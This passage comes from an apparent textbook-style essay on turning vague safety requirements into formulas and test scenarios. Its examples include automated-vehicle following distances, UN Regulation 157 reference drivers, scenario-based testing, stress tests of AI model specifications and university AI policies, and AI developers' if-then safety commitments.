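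d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The braking terms b_r and b_f now have different roles. b_r is the least that the rear car will brake once it responds, and b_f is the most that the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s². If we assume that the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, the terms are:

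| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | How far the rear car travels at its current speed before it responds | 30 m |
| ½ a ρ² | The extra distance if it was accelerating | 1 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) | Its braking distance from the 32 m/s it has now reached | 128 m |
| v_f² / (2 b_f) | The front car's braking distance, which we subtract | 56.25 m |

The minimum distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance falls to about 85 metres and the minimum distance to about 60.

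The formula doesn't determine which of the two results to use. Most cars can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, but not on a wet one, and passengers and the driver behind would prefer gentler braking. Gentler braking requires longer gaps, which reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 metres long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,000 cars an hour with gaps of 103 metres, compared with about 1,660 with gaps of 60 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into a 103-metre gap. The formula is exact, but whoever sets b_r still has to make the trade-off between safety and traffic flow that the word "sufficient" left open.

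RSS also requires the rear car to respond within ρ seconds when the distance becomes too short, then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Its guarantee has the form K, S ⊢ R, where S is the specification (this rule and the minimum distance), R is the requirement that no rear-end collisions occur, and K is the set of domain assumptions, including that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². That assumption fails if the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. A car following 60 metres behind would need up to 116 metres to stop at 6 m/s², so it could hit the wreck without having broken any rule.

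Some engineers have written the formula in signal temporal logic, which, as Manas and colleagues explain, measures the degree of compliance as well as whether a car complies. If the minimum distance is 60 metres, a car 75 metres behind has a margin of 15 metres, and one 55 metres behind has a margin of −5 metres. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to describe the dangerous situations in an international standard for testing automated vehicles.

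### "Reasonably foreseeable" in IEEE 2846

How hard must a developer assume that the car in front might brake? Safety standards usually answer that the developer must allow for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, a standard about the assumptions behind models such as RSS. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the properties of other road users' motion that a safety model has to make assumptions about, such as their speed, acceleration, braking and response time. Each assumption is a bound, so we can write the vague phrase as a formula:

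foreseeable ↔ (speed ≤ V) ∧ (braking ≤ B) ∧ (response time ≤ T) ∧ …

For a car following another, the important bound is B (b_f in RSS). The vehicle must be able to cope with any behaviour within the bounds, but it isn't expected to cope with everything outside them.

IEEE 2846 doesn't give values for V, B or T. Under the standard, an auditor could object to a developer that made no assumption about braking, but not to one that assumed other cars never brake harder than 3 m/s². Leaving the values open makes sense because people drive differently in Munich and Mumbai, and the standard is meant for both. But the phrase doesn't exclude anything until someone supplies the values.

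*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers derive reasonably foreseeable ranges from data on real driving, with limits that vary according to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer sets the bound B so that 99.9% of the hard braking in its traffic recordings falls below it. If its vehicles encounter a million cases of hard braking a year, about a thousand will exceed the bound. People still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, but they can now debate a specific number.

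### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the person at the wheel stays ready to take over. The original 2020 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation uses a simulated skilled, attentive human driver to determine what is preventable. If the simulated driver would have avoided a collision, the system must avoid it too.

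The regulation's guidance describes two such drivers. One comes from Japan, where, according to Wang and colleagues, researchers had trained drivers perform emergency braking to determine some of the parameters. When another car cuts in, this driver behaves as follows:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices that the other car is leaving its lane | When it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of the lane |
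| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Considers the situation dangerous | When a collision is less than 2 seconds away at current speeds |
| Moves from decision to braking | 0.75 seconds |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Engineers simulate this driver in thousands of cut-ins at different speeds and distances, and record which ones end in a collision. They do the same for cars that brake suddenly and for cars that change lanes and reveal an obstacle. They then compare the automated system against the resulting map of preventable and unpreventable collisions.

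The map depends on the driver's skill. Wang and colleagues note that a careless reference driver would allow dangerous systems, whereas an overcautious one would make automated cars too hesitant to be useful. Both of the regulation's drivers also respond only by braking, so the simulation would classify a crash as unpreventable even if a good driver could have avoided it by swerving into an empty lane.

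### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The other simulated driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues published in 2022. It starts braking gently when the gap gets uncomfortably small and brakes harder as the danger grows, whereas the driver in the Japanese model does nothing until the situation is dangerous and then brakes hard.

The model uses a safe distance and an unsafe distance. The gap is safe if the driver could avoid a collision with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and unsafe if even braking at 6 m/s² might not be enough. Both calculations assume that the car in front could brake at 7 m/s² and that the driver needs 0.75 seconds to react. The formulas are like the RSS distance formula without the acceleration term. For two cars at 30 m/s, the safe distance is about 71 metres and the unsafe distance about 33, leaving out small safety margins. As the gap shrinks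 from the safe distance to the unsafe one, the degree of danger rises evenly from 0 to 1, and the driver brakes at that fraction of 4 m/s². At 52 metres, the degree is 0.5 and the driver brakes at 2 m/s². A second calculation, which uses the cars' current movements to predict a collision, can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

This is fuzzy logic, but the degrees are calculated from speeds and distances that an engineer can measure, unlike the degrees for "strictly necessary". The numbers 4, 6 and 7 still have to be chosen.

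### Where the two drivers disagree

The two models can classify the same situation differently. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when a van doing 10 m/s moves into its lane 80 metres ahead. The gap is closing at 20 m/s, so a collision is four seconds away.

The fuzzy driver treats the gap as unsafe at once because its unsafe distance at these speeds is about 90 metres. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, during which the gap shrinks to 65 metres, it brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. It slows to the van's speed with more than 10 metres to spare, so the collision was preventable.

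On a literal reading of the Japanese model, the car does not respond until the collision is two seconds away, when the gap is 40 metres. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, 25 metres are left. By the time the car reaches full braking, about 13 metres are left and it is still approaching the van at nearly 18 m/s. It would need 21 metres to avoid the van, so it hits it at a relative speed of about 10 m/s. By this model the collision was unpreventable, and an automated car that also hit the van would pass.

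The difference comes from the two-second threshold. With the other parameters unchanged, two seconds are enough only if the gap is closing at less than about 52 km/h. This hardly mattered while the regulation applied only up to 60 km/h, but a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway will often close on slow vehicles faster than that. The Japanese driver has the advantage under full braking, because it brakes at 7.6 m/s² rather than 6. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s and both drivers decide to brake at the same moment, the Japanese driver needs about 17 metres and the fuzzy driver about 18. If a vehicle suddenly cut in at a distance between the two, the verdicts would be reversed, because only the Japanese driver could avoid a collision.

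Disagreements of this kind are common. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, compared 33 ways of measuring how safely a car follows another, including RSS, the Fuzzy Safety Model and a measure based on Regulation 157. They applied the measures to ordinary motorway driving and to a collection of crashes and near misses. The average agreement over all pairs of measures was 0.65, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They conclude that there is no consensus among the measures, and warn against accepting one merely because its results look reasonable. The average covers very different kinds of measure, so we can't infer from it how often the two simulated drivers in Regulation 157 would disagree on real roads.

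### The global regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It covers much more than staying in a lane on a motorway, and its central terms are broad. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A manufacturer can use RSS or a simulated driver in its argument, and an approval authority must then decide whether the argument is good enough.

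This is a reasonable way to handle city streets, where nobody could list every situation in advance. But two authorities could interpret "unreasonable risk" differently, and the effects would depend on which treaty a country has joined. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle from one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, so the most lenient authority could end up setting the standard for all. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

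Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to apply within about a month of the vote, but François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party behind the proposal, told AFP that they would start in January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object to a new regulation. As of December 2026, manufacturers in those countries are therefore probably still waiting for the rules to take effect.

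Some of the missing detail may come from national governments. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards that add more detailed technical requirements to the global rules. The global regulation also requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their systems perform on the road. If the stored data include speeds and distances, investigators will be able to check a following distance against any formula, including one the manufacturer did not use.

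## Using scenarios to describe, test and correct requirements

The two simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157 both look like a careful human on paper. The differences between them become clear only when somebody works through a particular case, such as a slow van moving into the lane 80 metres ahead. A scenario is a description of a course of events like this one, and it can be as loose as a sentence or as exact as a simulation run with every position fixed. People use scenarios to check that a formal text matches what they meant, to test whether a system satisfies it, and to find faults in texts that nobody has formalised.

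### Checking formulas against cases that experts have judged

A warehouse manager who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a given event would be acceptable. Cimatti and colleagues use such judgements in a check that they call scenario compatibility. As in their consistency check, a program looks for a trace that satisfies the requirements φ1 to φn, but this time together with a formula σ that describes the scenario:

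φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn ∧ σ

If experts consider the scenario acceptable but no trace matching it meets the requirements, the requirements are too strict. If experts consider it a breach but the program finds such a trace, the requirements are too weak.

The warehouse robot's two requirements are that it must stop within two seconds when somebody comes near, and that it must stand still once somebody has been near for two seconds. Suppose the managers want to allow a scenario in which a technician walks a metre from the robot for ten seconds and steers it slowly to its charging point. The program finds no trace and reports that the scenario conflicts with the first requirement. The managers exempt a steered robot from that requirement and run the check again. The program then reports a conflict with the second requirement, which they had forgotten.

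The managers also describe a breach, in which the robot's wheels stop in time but its lifting arm keeps turning and hits the person. The program finds a trace, because *stopped* means only that the robot's speed is zero. No formula mentions the arm, so the formulas allow it to do anything. Experts should therefore describe breaches in their own words before they see the glossary of predicates, or they may think only of events the glossary can express.

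A loosely worded scenario can hide a fault, because one matching trace is enough to pass. If the managers had written "a technician walks beside the moving robot" without a duration, the program could have produced a trace in which the technician is near for one second and then the robot stops. That trace satisfies both requirements, so the managers would still have believed that technicians could steer the robot.

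### Message sequence charts and implied scenarios

Many scenarios involve people or machines that send each other messages. Engineers often draw these scenarios as message sequence charts. Each participant has a vertical line, time runs down the page, and an arrow from one line to another stands for a message.

Suppose a scanner in the warehouse tells a map server where people are, and the robot asks the server before it moves. The managers draw a chart with these messages:

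| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor | Robot | Start work |
| 2 | Scanner | Map server | Positions of everyone on the floor |
| 3 | Robot | Map server | Is my route clear? |
| 4 | Map server | Robot | Yes or no |
| 5 | Supervisor | Robot | Stop work |

The robot may repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as needed, and the whole sequence can begin again after step 5. In every run the managers drew, the scanner reports after the robot starts work and before the robot's first question.

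However, the map server receives no signal when the robot starts or stops. Once it has a report, it may answer any number of questions. After a lunch break, the robot could start work and send a question about its route before the scanner has sent a new report, and the server would answer with the positions from before lunch. Each participant would have followed its own line in the chart, but together they would have produced a run that nobody drew. Computer scientists call such a run an implied scenario.

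To find implied scenarios, a program builds a model of each participant from that participant's line alone, runs the models together, and looks for runs that don't match any chart. The managers must then judge each of these runs. They add the acceptable ones to the charts, and to prevent an unacceptable one they have to give some participant information that it lacked. Here, the supervisor could tell the map server to discard its old report whenever the robot starts work. A rule that the robot must not rely on old positions wouldn't help, because the robot can't tell how old they are. A safety standard that divides duties among a manufacturer, an importer and an authority can have the same problem, since each sees only part of what happens.

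### One cut-in at four levels of detail

Engineers who test automated cars need to turn a sentence such as "another car cuts in" into something a simulator can run. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, traces this way of testing to the PEGASUS research project and lists four levels of description. Here is a cut-in at each level, with illustrative numbers:

| Level | Form | The cut-in |
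|---|---|---|
| Functional | Prose | A slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated car |
| Abstract | Constraints in logic | ahead ∧ ¬same_lane ∧ F (ahead ∧ same_lane ∧ slower) |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Automated car's speed 20–35 m/s; other car's speed 10–30 m/s; other car's sideways speed 0.5–2 m/s; gap 0.2–2 seconds |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 30 m/s; 20 m/s; 1 m/s; 1 second (30 metres) |

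In the concrete scenario, the gap closes at 10 m/s. If neither car reacted, they would collide after three seconds, shortly before the other car finished moving 3.5 metres sideways into the lane.

The ranges at the logical level mistakenly allow the automated car to travel at 22 m/s and the other car at 28 m/s, although the sentence and the formula require the other car to be slower. To fix this, we need a condition that links the two speeds. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that the original definition of a logical scenario permits such conditions. However, practitioners rarely used them, and the version of the industry's OpenSCENARIO standard that handles parameter ranges doesn't include them.

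The abstract level of scenario description developed last. According to Neurohr and colleagues, engineers who needed simulator input began with concrete values and widened them into ranges, while logic researchers separately wrote constraints on traffic to prove properties of it. A later language, OpenSCENARIO DSL (2022), focuses on the abstract level.

Logical scenarios are better for generating tests, because a program can pick a value from each range and produce thousands of test cases in seconds. With an abstract scenario, the program has to search for a run that satisfies the formula, and for some logics no program can always find one. Abstract scenarios are better for recognising a cut-in in a recording of real traffic, because a program can check the recording against the formula, much as we checked the alarm log. With a logical scenario, it would have to work out which settings, if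 any, could have produced the recording.

An abstract scenario can also be much shorter than a logical one. Suppose a driver may do one of two things at each of 20 moments. A one-line formula can leave all these choices open and so cover 2^20, or about a million, courses of events. In a logical scenario, the parameters must represent every choice explicitly. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that logical scenarios work well for people who start from data, and abstract ones for people who start from expert knowledge.

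Even a concrete scenario doesn't determine everything that happens. The values in the table fix how the scene begins, but different automated cars tested with the same values will respond differently and produce different traces.

### Sampling with Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of cars, people and other objects. A tester can specify the distribution of distances between cars in heavy traffic, set the location to any three-lane road in the city, and add conditions that must hold. The computer then draws scenes at random.

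According to Neurohr and colleagues, Scenic handles conditions by rejection, drawing values and discarding any that fail. If we draw both speeds in the cut-in evenly from their ranges and require the other car to be slower, the program discards about one draw in six, which adds little running time. But if a condition holds in only one draw in a million, the program may run for a long time without producing a test, and its failure to produce one doesn't show that the situation is impossible.

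*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) combines Scenic with VerifAI, a toolkit that runs each test in a simulator and checks the resulting trace against a formula in metric temporal logic. VerifAI also calculates the margin by which a trace passes, so testers can look for failures near the cases that barely passed.

### From the simulator to the test track

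Simulation testing relies on the domain assumption that the simulator behaves like the road in the ways that matter. Without it, we can't conclude that a car that is safe in simulation is safe on the road. Fremont and colleagues tested this assumption with a real automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of part of the site in the simulator.

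In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway, and continues. The Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The pedestrian always walked in a straight line at 1 m/s. VerifAI sorted the simulated cases into safe and unsafe ones, and the researchers chose representative cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

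Of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and none ended in a collision. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which track tests to run, since they are slow and expensive. It was less reliable as evidence of safety, because about one in fifteen cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. These percentages could come from as few as eight unsafe and fifteen safe cases, so they are best treated as rough estimates. The researchers also picked the cases to represent different kinds of behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often such a car would fail in traffic.

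The paths of the car and the pedestrian looked similar in both settings, but details such as the smallest distance between them differed. Part of the variation came from the car's software, which sometimes behaved differently when the researchers repeated exactly the same simulation, so passing a test once is weak evidence about such software.

### How the choice of parameters changes the verdict

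Whoever writes a scenario also has to choose which features of the situation to make parameters, and makes an assumption about each feature left out. Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by the cars' initial speeds and positions and assumes that the car cutting in keeps a constant speed. Real drivers often brake or accelerate while they change lanes.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such simplifications matter. They found 2,992 cut-ins in highD, the recordings of German motorway traffic, and kept the 362 in which the other car was clearly slower and moved in less than two seconds ahead. Nobody had come close to crashing in these recordings, so the researchers simulated each cut-in ten times with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2, which gave 3,620 simulations. They ran each one with the other car's recorded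 movements, and again with a simplified version that kept only the chosen parameters.

If a simulated driver crashes in the recorded version but not in the simplified one, the simplified test has missed a failure. If the driver crashes only in the simplified version, the test has raised a false alarm. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the simplified test catches, and *precision* is the share of its reported failures that are real. The F1 score combines them:

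F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

For example, suppose there are 100 real failures, and the simplified test catches 80 of them but also flags 40 cases that are not failures. Recall is 80%, precision is 67% (80 of the 120 flagged cases), and the F1 score is about 0.73.

For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter improved the scores. Assuming an instant lane change made most of them much worse, because the driver behind had less time to react and the test showed dangers that weren't in the recorded version. When de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a car ahead that brakes, tests using the regulation's choice of parameters missed many failures. This is more worrying than a false alarm, because a system could pass the simplified test and still fail when the car ahead braked as a real one had.

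The best choice of parameters also depended on the system under test and on what counted as a failure. The simulated driver from Japan, which ignores whether the car ahead is braking, crashed in 1,303 of 4,820 simulations with a braking car ahead, while the Fuzzy Safety Model crashed in 15. For a driver that ignores braking, a small change in how the other car brakes can turn a pass into a crash, so a test that smooths out the braking may give the wrong result.

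The number of combinations grows too quickly to include every parameter. With ten values each, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and seven give 10 million. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify the parameters they choose. They would also keep some simulations of unsimplified recordings, partly to monitor whether the parameters still fit.

### What scenario coverage can establish

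Testers often report coverage, meaning how much of a declared set of scenarios or criteria they have tried. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) define coverage for AI systems as the weighted share of the criteria that the tests exercise. Their example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak and "must not increase transmission risk". They split this requirement into criteria that a person can answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", such as whether the chatbot asks about someone's vaccination status instead of assuming it. Experts weight each criterion by how serious a failure would be.

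If three criteria have weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the tests cover only those with weights of 6 and 1, coverage is 70%. The chatbot may have failed both, because coverage measures which criteria were tested, not whether the chatbot met them. And if nobody thought to include a criterion about advising infected people to stay at home, even 100% coverage would not show whether the chatbot gives that advice. The figure is still useful, because people can ask a company that claims to have tested its chatbot for "medical safety" to show its list of criteria.

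Testing a system on random draws from a scenario can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If 3,000 independent draws all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one draw in 1,000 would fail, because a system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to the ranges and probabilities in the scenario, and only if the simulator is accurate. A program that searches for failures is better at finding them than random sampling, but its results don't show how common they are.

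Neither method amounts to verification. *SceML* (2021) compares test methods and notes that scenario-based testing examines critical situations more directly than driving long distances but, unlike formal verification, can't claim to cover all scenarios. A proof about the RSS distance formula covers every combination of speeds that its assumptions allow, including those that no simulation has tested.

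### Stress-testing AI model specifications

If a good scenario has no acceptable outcome under the text, the text may be at fault rather than the system. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to model specifications, the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave. They focused on OpenAI's, which they describe as the only detailed one publicly available at the time.

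They started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph saying that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve their company's IT costs, with no caveats, for a board meeting in 30 minutes. The models also wrote versions of each request that favoured one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios.

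Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every answer on it. The disagreement among a group of models M on a scenario x is

D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v1, v2} of STD({r_i^v : i ∈ M})

Here r_i^v is the score of model i for value v, and STD is the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. D is the larger of the two values' standard deviations. Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0 on the first value and 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4 on the second. The standard deviations are about 2.6 and 0.6, so D is 2.6. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to score three or more points apart on the same value.

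They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five models tested. Each judge read the whole specification and rated each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and a majority vote decided whether to flag it. Flagged answers include both ambiguous ones and clear breaches.

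All five answers were flagged in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification. If five models respond to a request in very different ways, at least one should comply with a clear and consistent specification, so when all five fail, there may be no way to comply.

Some of their examples show a conflict between clauses. The specification tells models to "assume best intentions", but it also restricts harmful information without listing every risk. When a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, answering may break the restriction, while refusing may break the instruction to assume best intentions. Other examples show where the specification lacks detail. All of the models rightly refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence,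 but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed every answer, so the specification apparently gives no reason to prefer the helpful ones.

### Rival explanations for the disagreement

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. The companies train their models on different data and with different aims, so disagreement among all twelve is weak evidence about OpenAI's document in particular. Even two models from the same company, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, often disagreed about biology, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic ran on Opus. The filter blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, and rewriting a specification wouldn't have changed that.

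The comparison of the five OpenAI models partly answers this objection, because all five are supposed to follow the same text. Differences in training could explain why their answers vary, but they less easily explain why every answer fails. In one scenario about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, some models stressed fairness and others stressed market forces, and the judges thought both approaches broke the instruction to be objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly neutral answer may not exist. But all five models may have missed a balanced answer that did exist, in which case the instruction was clear and the models were at fault.

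Errors by the judges are another possible cause. They flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the answers, or 40% on average. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The real judges agreed 72% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

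This is usually considered moderate agreement. The results also depend heavily on the voting rule. If a single judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, all five answers fail in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

Random slips can't explain the pattern, though. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, at least one answer was flagged in 82.1% of cases and all five in 5.1%. If the flags had fallen on the answers independently, the 82.1% figure would imply a 29% chance of a flag for each answer, and all five would have been flagged in only about 0.2% of cases. Something about the scenarios affected all five answers. The cause might be a fault in the specification, or a sensitive topic that makes the judges strict whatever the answer says.

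The scenarios were written to force a choice, which could also have created some of the disagreement. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and found that allowing only two answers can conceal the lack of a firm preference. When asked which of two values matters more, the models replied "depends" or "equal preference" at least 48% of the time if those answers were allowed. This is only indirect evidence against Zhang and colleagues, whose models answered in their own words and could take a middle position. But a model with no settled preference might answer differently on another day, so it would be worth comparing the disagreement among the five models with the variation in each model's repeated answers.

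The individual cases are the most convincing evidence. In one, a user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. As judges, o3 found no false statements and passed the answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories breaks the duty to be factually accurate. The text doesn't specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. High disagreement between judges is therefore a good way to choose which scenarios an editor should read first, but the editor must still decide what, if anything, is wrong with the text.

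### Tracing a disagreement to a clause

A more direct test keeps the readers and the cases the same and changes only the text. Berlin and Swanda (2026) ran such a test at Cisco, which sells AI security products, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work on definitions of harmful content, such as harassment, that software uses to sort conversations. Six language models labeled the same conversations twice, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with a detailed document they call a constitution. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

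GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations about whether the user intended harassment when given the paragraph, but in only 0.4 when given the constitution, a 57-fold reduction. Other reductions were smaller. For non-violent crime, the rate fell from 7.2 to 2.8. Since the models and conversations stayed the same, the change in the text must have caused the drop.

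However, fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean a better definition. Under the harassment constitution, readers should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and harassment is rare, at about 9 conversations in 1,000. If a stricter text leads the models to flag less, they will disagree less often even if the definition is no clearer. A definition that covered nothing would produce perfect agreement. Cisco hasn't published the constitutions, so outsiders can't check how much of the drop in disagreements came from clearer wording.

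To improve a constitution, Berlin and Swanda have models from different companies label real conversations, and collect the cases where the models disagree. Models from one family may misread the text in the same way, and their agreement would then hide a gap. An AI system traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution, explains what is unclear and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models label the same conversations again to test whether the edit worked. For example, one edit settled how to label a threat that somebody quotes in order to report it.

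They also compared the harassment labels with those of human annotators on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The first version of the constitution excluded political criticism and missed many requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. After a series of narrow edits, its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but the later version still missed 48% of the conversations that people had labelled as harassment.

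After the editing, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the test conversations. In most of the cases the researchers examined, each model cited a different provision of the same document. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The constitution has a setting for the level of suspicion, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently. Berlin and Swanda accept that not every disagreement points to a gap in the definition.

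Human annotators can disagree even when the text is clear. The constitution for non-violent crime lists piracy of copyrighted works, yet three out of four of the researchers' annotators didn't flag a request to download a film illegally. The annotators had followed their own sense of what counts as crime, and the researchers found about a hundred similar cases.

### Stress-testing university policies

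The same approach can find gaps in rules for institutions, with a person reading the documents instead of a model acting on them. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and checked whether each university's documents settle 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases. He fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules before assessing the cases.

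The scenarios form five groups of three, and the AI system acts with less human control with each step in a group. In one group, an AI system first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends class in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. These scenarios test in practice for open texture, because the policies assumed that anyone who attends a class or brings an appeal is human.

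A case counted as resolved if the documents gave a specific answer with a complete procedure. It counted as "structured discretion" if they named a decision-maker and set out criteria, a procedure and a way to appeal. Any other case counted as indeterminate, however good the rest of the policy was.

| What the AI system does | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
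| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts autonomously | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

Poudyal was the only coder, so another reader might have scored some cases differently. He looked only at public documents, and a university may have internal procedures that fill some of the gaps. He designed the autonomous scenarios to go beyond what the policies were written for, so the 55 indeterminate cases aren't an estimate of how often these universities will face cases their policies don't resolve.

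The type of gap is more informative than the total number of gaps. Poudyal found no direct conflicts between documents. In 50 cases, the documents named who should decide, such as a lecturer or a committee, but not on what grounds or by what process. A search for missing names would not have found these gaps. To repair these clauses, a university would need to add criteria, a procedure and a route of appeal, but it wouldn't first need to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to attend a lecture.

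## AI developers' if-then commitments written as formulas

The university policies that Poudyal studied often named a decision-maker without giving grounds for the decision. AI developers' safety frameworks have similar gaps, but their central promise is easy to write in logic. Developers promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk, which researchers call an if-then commitment.

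### The parts of a commitment

A typical example is the promise about biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). We can break it into seven parts:

| Part | Question | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets the promise off? | A model reaches the "High" level |
| Threshold | What counts as that level? | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 |
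| Evidence | How does the developer find out? | It runs capability evaluations |
| Duty | What must it do? | Apply safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard |
| Deadline | By when? | Before it releases the model outside the company |
| Actor | Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Escape clause | When can the duty shrink? | When another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |

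In the framework Zhu describes, the escape clause is in a separate section. Translators should look for all seven parts, because a developer can usually fill in any missing part later as it likes.

### The basic formula

Leaving the escape clause aside, we can write a generic commitment, for every model m and threshold t, as

G (crossed(m, t) → (¬deployed(m) W safeguarded(m, t)))

W stands for "weak until". The formula p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The whole formula therefore means that whenever model m has crossed threshold t, m is not deployed until its safeguards are in place. The ordinary "until" would require the safeguards to be in place eventually, so a developer that permanently shelved a dangerous model without adding safeguards would violate its commitment.

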